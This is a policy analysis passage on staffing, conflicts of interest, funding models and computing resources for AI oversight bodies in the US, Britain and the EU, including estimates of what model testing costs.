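Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US centre, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and one of the first people in the AI Office's safety unit came from Google. Such people know how developers train models and what a safety report might leave out. They may also trust old colleagues too readily, or avoid offending a company they hope to join. The second problem is harder to police because nobody knows in advance where an official will work next.

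Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. US law forbids officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests unless they obtain a waiver or qualify for an exemption. Officials who own such shares usually have to sell them or stay out of the matter (recusal). Staff at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares that are not publicly traded, so selling them can be slow or need the company's consent. Mahmood says that having to give up these shares, as well as a private-sector income, makes AI experts hesitate to join the government.

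Recusal keeps such people available for other work, but it can leave a small team short of expertise. US rules generally keep new staff away from their former employer's business for the first year. If a regulator's only two biologists both came from the same developer, nobody could run the biology tests on that developer's models during that year. The regulator can avoid this by hiring the two from different companies or by borrowing a biologist from a university.

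Waiting periods apply mainly when people leave. For two years after leaving, EU officials must tell their institution about any new job, and the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Britain can also impose waiting periods of up to two years. Former US officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, though they can usually do other work for that company.

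The main objection to strict rules is that they shrink an already small pool of candidates. Someone who could earn $500,000 at a company would lose $250,000 by waiting six months, more than a year's salary at CAISSI. The government could pay people while they wait. If 17 testers each stayed four years, about four would leave each year, and paying them for six months at the top of the scale would cost roughly $415,000 a year, a modest price for removing much of the temptation to please a future employer.

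A regulator can also vary its conflict-of-interest rules by job. Officials who decide on fines or on a model's release should hold no shares in any developer and should have to wait after leaving before they join one. Staff who write general test software have much less opportunity to favour a company, so disclosure and recusal are probably enough for them.

### Access and money from developers

In May 2026 the US centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2 added a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release, though an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90.

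Because AISI and CAISI test by agreement, a developer that dislikes their findings can give them less time with its next model or a more limited version of it. Testers therefore have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody threatens them. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access.

AISI has done some useful work despite depending on cooperation. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, though the companies chose what to include.

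Company funding for staff also needs safeguards. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and other projects at NIST. The Institute for Progress supports it as a flexible way to find talent. But a fellow who is paid by a developer and hopes for a renewal is badly placed to criticise that developer's model. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, with NIST alone choosing the fellows and deciding what they work on. NIST should also publish the donors' names.

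### The US centre in 2026

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February 2025, soon after President Trump's second term began, that NIST's probationary employees expected imminent dismissal, which threatened to gut the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. NIST has since lost more than 700 jobs, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

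In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted four days. The department told The Daily Signal only that it had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". A concern about conflicts of interest would have been reasonable, but having Burns recuse himself from work on Anthropic's models could have addressed it.

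Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a pause while the government carried out the June 2 order, and links it to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Some officials thought these tests duplicated the centre's work.

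Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26. In a letter, he asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible and pointed to its assessments of Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for a method of attacking a power grid, but it is much harder to justify for a general comparison of a Chinese model with American ones, like the one the centre published as recently as May.

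Fall resigned in July after three months. The department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the centre's acting head while still running NIST. In early November, about 16 weeks later, the centre still had no permanent director.

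On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government made decisions about AI.

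ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the arrangement was informal, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. It also mentions other departures from the centre but doesn't say how many. Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work and alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

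The second view has some merit, because technical skill alone had not given the centre much influence. In June the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers. Officials who work near those advisers might at least be heard.

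But Cairncross, who is to supervise the transferred officials, was among those who ordered the halt in publication. By November the centre had not resumed its reports, and its annual appropriation had not grown. The critics therefore have the better case so far, though a month is a short time to judge by. The White House could answer them by putting the reporting lines in writing and letting the centre publish its findings after a fixed delay, with only details useful to an attacker removed. Outsiders would then know what the centre had advised, even if ministers or presidents rejected it.

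### Judging a body's staffing

Legislators checking whether an oversight body can do its job should start with its vacancies and how long each has lasted. The AI Office was still looking for a scientific adviser at least nine months after applications closed. Legislators also need to compare the number of filled posts with an estimate of how many the work requires, because a body can reduce its vacancy rate by abolishing posts.

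Length of service shows whether the body is retaining its staff's expertise. It helps to ask for figures by profession, because a single average can hide a problem, for instance if lawyers stay ten years and engineers leave after one. It also helps to ask where people go next. If most departing testers join the same developer, the regulator should check how it handled that company's models.

Technical staff made up about 36% of AISI in August 2025. The AI Office's mostly technical safety unit makes up less than 30% of that office. A lower share may be sensible for a regulator that imposes fines, because it needs more lawyers than a testing institute does, as long as it still has two specialists for each serious danger.

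Published reports let outsiders check the quality of the work. In the documents where companies credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they credited none to the US centre. That could reflect weaker testing, less access or a decision not to publicise its findings. The centre has reportedly continued to test models since its reports stopped, so the number of publications is now a poor guide to its staff's work. Congress could ask in confidence how many models the centre has tested, how long it had to test each one and which findings led developers to make changes.

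## Paying for oversight and supplying it with compute

An oversight body needs money for its staff and chips for its tests. A government can pay for both out of taxes, charge the companies it regulates, or put a levy on chips. The choice affects how steady the budget is, who can put pressure on the body, and who bears the cost.

| Source of money | Stability | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
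| Yearly appropriation | Low, since it can change every year | From companies, but not from politicians | Taxpayers |
| Fee per application | Follows the workload | At risk if applicants can bargain over deadlines | Applicants |
| Annual fee on regulated companies | High, once the courts accept the method | Good if companies cannot negotiate or withhold it | Large companies, if small ones are exempt |
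| Levy on chips or compute | Follows chip sales, unless the rate adjusts | Good, because no single decision affects the income | All chip buyers, including hospitals and universities |
| Share of licensed exports | Very low | Poor, because approvals bring in money | Exporters and their customers |

### Yearly appropriations

Congress funds BIS and CAISI in two steps. It first authorises how much each agency may receive, then appropriates the money separately. It can appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing.

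In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give the US centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's 2026 appropriation. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

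At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, $20 million would pay for 57 people and $100 million for 285, with nothing left for computing. A larger budget is also of limited use if the cap prevents the centre from hiring more experts.

Saxena reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal basis with a federal override of many state AI laws. This gives the centre a second route into law, but makes its future depend on the override, which is much more divisive.

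The appropriation is also late. The 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on November 12. The bill totals about $81 billion and also covers NASA and the federal prisons, so a dispute over either can delay the money for testing AI. In the meantime, agencies normally continue at the previous year's funding level, which makes it hard to hire for new duties.

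BIS depends on the same bill. In June, Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim proposed more funding for BIS, along with technical advisory committees on chips and AI (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). But in 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, so an appropriation does not guarantee that an agency can spend the money.

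Britain also funds its institute, AISI, through taxes, and gives it about eight times the annual budget of the US centre, according to ABC News, which also reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. OpenAI may want competent testers, or it may prefer a voluntary federal body to binding state laws. If Congress appropriates the money, at least OpenAI does not pay the testers itself.

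### The Digital Services Act fee

The EU charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission calculates the fee roughly as follows:

1. It estimates what supervision will cost in the following year.
2. It divides this by the number of services it supervises to get a basic amount.
3. It adjusts the basic amount for each service's number of EU users and for how much of the year the service was covered.
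4. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

The European Commission collected €54.8 million in 2025 to pay for its work in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That averages about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services. Every company paid on time. Because fees are capped, a company with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million.

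The Commission may spend the money only on this supervision, so other departments cannot take it when budgets are tight. Even with this secure income, the Commission recruited staff later than expected. This was part of the reason it spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had planned for in 2025. It will count the surplus of €15.7 million towards its costs in 2027.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. The Commission had counted users with help from the data firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and had set out its method in an annex to each company's bill. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills because the method was an essential part of the calculation and should have been set out in a delegated act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the court found no error in the obligation to pay. It left the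 fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure.

Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun. By then there were eleven court cases over the fees, including some brought by Google, Amazon and Zalando. A legislature that plans to charge AI developers could avoid much of this litigation by writing the method for calculating fees into the law.

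The two companies also objected that profitable firms pay while loss-making rivals with many users pay nothing, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. The objection is even stronger for AI, because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI made no profit in the previous year, its fee is capped at zero. A fee for AI oversight would work better if it were based on revenue and exempted small companies.

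The AI Act has no equivalent fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money in the EU's general budget. Colleagues who supervise ChatGPT as a search engine, by contrast, can charge for their work.

### Nuclear plants and new drugs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills applicants a little over $300 an hour for staff time, and each operating reactor also pays an annual fee of roughly $5 million. Congress still sets the agency's budget every year, so the fees save taxpayers money but don't make the agency independent of politics. When a plant closes, the remaining plants cover more of the fixed costs, which led Congress to limit the annual fee in 2018. Congress has since cut the hourly rate by about half for companies that apply to build advanced reactors.

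AI oversight would have a similar problem, because a handful of developers would share the cost. The amount each paid would also depend on whether the regulator charged by the hour or by the year. Hourly billing is fair to a company whose models need little attention, but unlike an annual fee, it gives developers a reason to resist a long investigation.

Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $4.7 million to apply for approval of a drug that needs clinical data, and about $440,000 a year for each approved product. Small companies can usually have the application fee waived the first time they apply. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the FDA now aims to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months of accepting the application.

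The usual objection to such fees is that a regulator comes to treat the companies that pay it as customers. The drug fees give this some support. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees, since a company pays for its application whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

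Public funding does not prevent capture either. The FAA did not charge Boeing for certifying the 737 MAX, but it left much of the work to Boeing's own employees. A legislature can reduce the risk from fees by setting them in law, keeping companies out of negotiations over how the regulator works, and making sure the regulator loses no money when it refuses approval.

Letting a regulator keep its fines would create the opposite incentive, giving it a reason to pursue the richest companies instead of the most dangerous conduct. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on the social network X in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act was nearly three times what fee-funded supervision cost that year.

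American law complicates the use of fees. According to the *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023) from ACUS, an agency that advises the US government on administrative procedure, a service that people are charged a user fee for should directly benefit whoever pays. A licence meets that standard because the applicant gets permission to do something. Testing models for their usefulness to terrorists mainly benefits everyone else, so a charge for it looks more like a tax, which Congress would need to impose explicitly.

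### Export licences and the government's share of chip sales

BIS cannot charge for export licences because the U.S. Congress prohibited any fee for submitting, processing or considering an application. The November 2026 rule on chips will therefore bring BIS more applications but no more money. The section of the law that prohibits fees also says BIS should generally decide within 30 days. The NRC does not charge for its export licences either.

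A fee would be tiny compared with the value of the chips. Suppose that BIS needed 18 more licensing officers for 2,000 extra applications, as in the earlier illustration, and that each officer cost $200,000 a year:

18 × $200,000 ÷ 2,000 = $1,800 per application

An order of 10,000 H200s is worth at least $250 million. Congress could allow a fee and exempt small exporters, who might find $1,800 expensive.

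The government collects large sums from chip sales to China, but not for BIS. When it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the money would help pay down the national debt (Zafar, *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA's 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*). The 25% tariff on the H200 came in January 2026. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes it as largely a condition for selling to China. The tariff exempts chips for building up the American technology supply chain, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). Tariff revenue normally goes to the Treasury's general account, and agencies need Congress's permission to keep money they collect. The draft spending bill would let another part of the Commerce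 Department keep $12 million in fees for its trade work.

If the tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 25, the government received about $600 million, more than two and a half times BIS's annual budget. But Nvidia then stopped shipping and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. An agency that had hired staff with that money would have needed another way to pay them within weeks. It would also have lost income whenever it refused a licence. Congress would do better to let the Treasury keep the tariff and to give BIS a fixed amount.

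### What a levy would have to raise

At €150,000 each, the 160 staff that Pour Demain wants for the EU would cost:

160 × €150,000 = €24 million a year

The Commission's accounts support that price. The fee-funded work under the Digital Services Act took the equivalent of 138 full-time staff in 2025, at an average of €153,000 each, including offices and social contributions. The Commission spent about as much again on contractors, outside experts and computer systems, which brought the total to about €308,000 per person. At that rate, 160 staff would cost about €49 million.

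Cloud companies invest on a far larger scale. Amazon said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year. At $1.17 to the euro, €24 million is about $28 million:

$28 million ÷ $200 billion ≈ 0.014%

Amazon invests that much in about 75 minutes. The fuller budget of €49 million (about $57 million) would be 0.029% of Amazon's annual investment, or two and a half hours' worth.

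A levy on chips could also have a very low rate. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Epoch Times' *輝達營收翻倍 H200晶片斷供中國* (2026), or $463 billion at an annual rate. Raising $57 million from that would take a levy of about 0.012%, or $3 on a $25,000 chip. But the EU cannot tax Nvidia's sales outside Europe. If Europe bought a twentieth of the chips, the levy would have to be 20 times higher, or about $62 a chip.

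Even a $62 levy would hardly discourage anyone from buying a chip, but a European chip levy would charge the wrong companies. A developer that trained its model in Texas and sold it in Paris would pay nothing, while a German hospital would pay for every chip it bought. The EU would do better to charge developers that sell powerful models in its market, much as it charges online platforms. A chip levy suits the United States better, because most of the chips are there and a few companies buy them.

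A levy based on declared training compute would give developers a reason to declare less, and regulators already find those figures hard to check. Installed chips are easier to count. A levy could start at a threshold of computing power, such as the 12 million TPP in BIS's remote-access rule, to exempt most universities and hospitals.

If the rate were fixed, income would rise and fall with the chip market. Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly doubled in a year, and a slump could cut it just as quickly. The government should therefore set the oversight budget first and adjust the rate every year to raise that amount, as the Commission does with its platform fee.

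### What it costs to test a model

Testing takes little compute compared with training, but enough to strain a small agency's budget. Suppose a regulator gives a model the 289 software and cybersecurity tasks in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The model makes ten attempts at each, uses 10 million tokens per attempt and has 400 billion active parameters:

289 × 10 × 10^7 ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 tokens

2.9 × 10^10 × 8 × 10^11 ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

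Memory often limits chips' speed during inference, so an H100 might reach only 10% of its peak speed. At that rate, the tests would take about 65,000 chip-hours and cost about $130,000 at $2 an hour. The regulator would need 97 H100s to finish in four weeks.

Chips for testing 32 models a year would cost about $4.2 million, and chips for testing 96 would cost about $12.5 million. The earlier estimate was that 96 models would need 51 testers, who would cost about $18 million at $350,000 each. Staff and chips for 96 models would together cost roughly $30 million a year, one and a half times what the House bill would authorise for the US centre.

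The number of tokens per attempt is the least certain figure. If harder tasks needed 100 million, testing each model would cost $1.3 million. A regulator that could not afford this would have to stop the attempts early, and might conclude that a model lacked an ability it would have shown with more tokens.

To find out whether someone could train away a model's safeguards, a tester might train it on another billion tokens. This would take only about 1,700 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, or $3,400, but the tester would need the weights or some other way to modify the model. Checking a developer's account of a 10^26 FLOP training run by repeating even 1% of it would cost about $1.4 million.

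Developers can spare a tester these costs by offering free access to the model on their own machines, but they can then usually see the test questions. A developer could train its next model on those questions, or learn from them which dangers the regulator has not thought of. It could also limit how much free access the tester gets. Running the model on government machines would avoid these problems, but the government would then need security strong enough to protect the weights from theft.

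### Public computing for researchers

Governments have also built or planned shared machines for researchers who cannot afford commercial chips. The table compares four of them with OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. It counts each GH200, which combines an Nvidia AI chip with a general-purpose processor, as one H100.

| Public machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
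|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Horizon, University of Texas at Austin (planned size) | About 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| CalCompute, California | None yet | None yet | None yet |

The machines are much smaller than OpenAI's, but they could still handle a large training run. If JUPITER trained only one model, at 40% of its peak speed, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. In practice, many projects share it, but a project with 1% of the machine for a month could still perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than it took to train AlphaFold 2.

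**United States.** The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a description of their project, and those accepted get time on government machines or on services donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The committee that approved the bill on the US centre also voted 29–0 for a bill to make the resource permanent. Obernolte, who sponsored both bills, fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

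The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run the National Science Foundation's new operations centre for the resource (Jamison 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The foundation is also launching a $100 million programme that will start with ten regional hubs (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If each hub received $10 million and spent all of it on H100s, it could buy 400, with nothing left for servers or electricity.

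The White House has promised $5 billion for AI in science, but total federal research funding will probably fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). More chips will help less if universities have to lay off the people who would use them.

California's frontier model law, SB 53, also calls for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. A group of academics, officials and other experts has until January 1, 2027 to propose how it should work. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, so for now CalCompute is just a plan.

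**Europe and Britain.** Researchers, start-ups and small companies can apply for time on the EU's shared supercomputers, often for free. The EU also wants to help companies build "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. Britain awards time on its Isambard-AI supercomputer through competitions for academics and smaller companies, and plans to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

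A lot of safety research does not need a frontier-sized cluster. A public cluster could therefore support it, even though critics can fairly say that a government will never match the leading companies and that its chips will soon be out of date. Sixteen H100s can run a large open model, so a few hundred chips would let many universities look for hidden behaviour or check a company's published claims. The cluster's managers could reserve a share of the chips for such work and refuse projects that might produce dangerous models. They can do this more easily than a commercial cloud provider, because applicants already have to explain what they want the chips for.

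### Machines for the oversight bodies

AISI is in the best position of the three testing bodies because it has priority access to Britain's public AI computing. The 97 H100s in the example are less than 2% of Isambard-AI, so AISI could run several such tests at once without displacing many academics. But hundreds of outside researchers use Isambard-AI, which makes it less suitable for the weights of an unreleased model, which need a separate, locked-down system.

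The AI Office can require a developer to give it access to a model over the internet or to provide the source code, so it can test the model on the developer's machines. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help build and run tests. The EU's supercomputers belong to a partnership of the EU, national governments and private members, so the office needs an agreement to use them at short notice.

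The largest government machines suitable for CAISSI are at the Energy Department's laboratories, which also have experience with nuclear secrets. The Energy and Commerce departments agreed in 2024 to work together on testing AI models. A useful next step would be to guarantee CAISSI a number of chip-hours a year, with priority over other users when a developer is about to release a model. If the centre had to wait three weeks, it would lose most of the 30 days of early access that companies may give the government under the June 2026 order.
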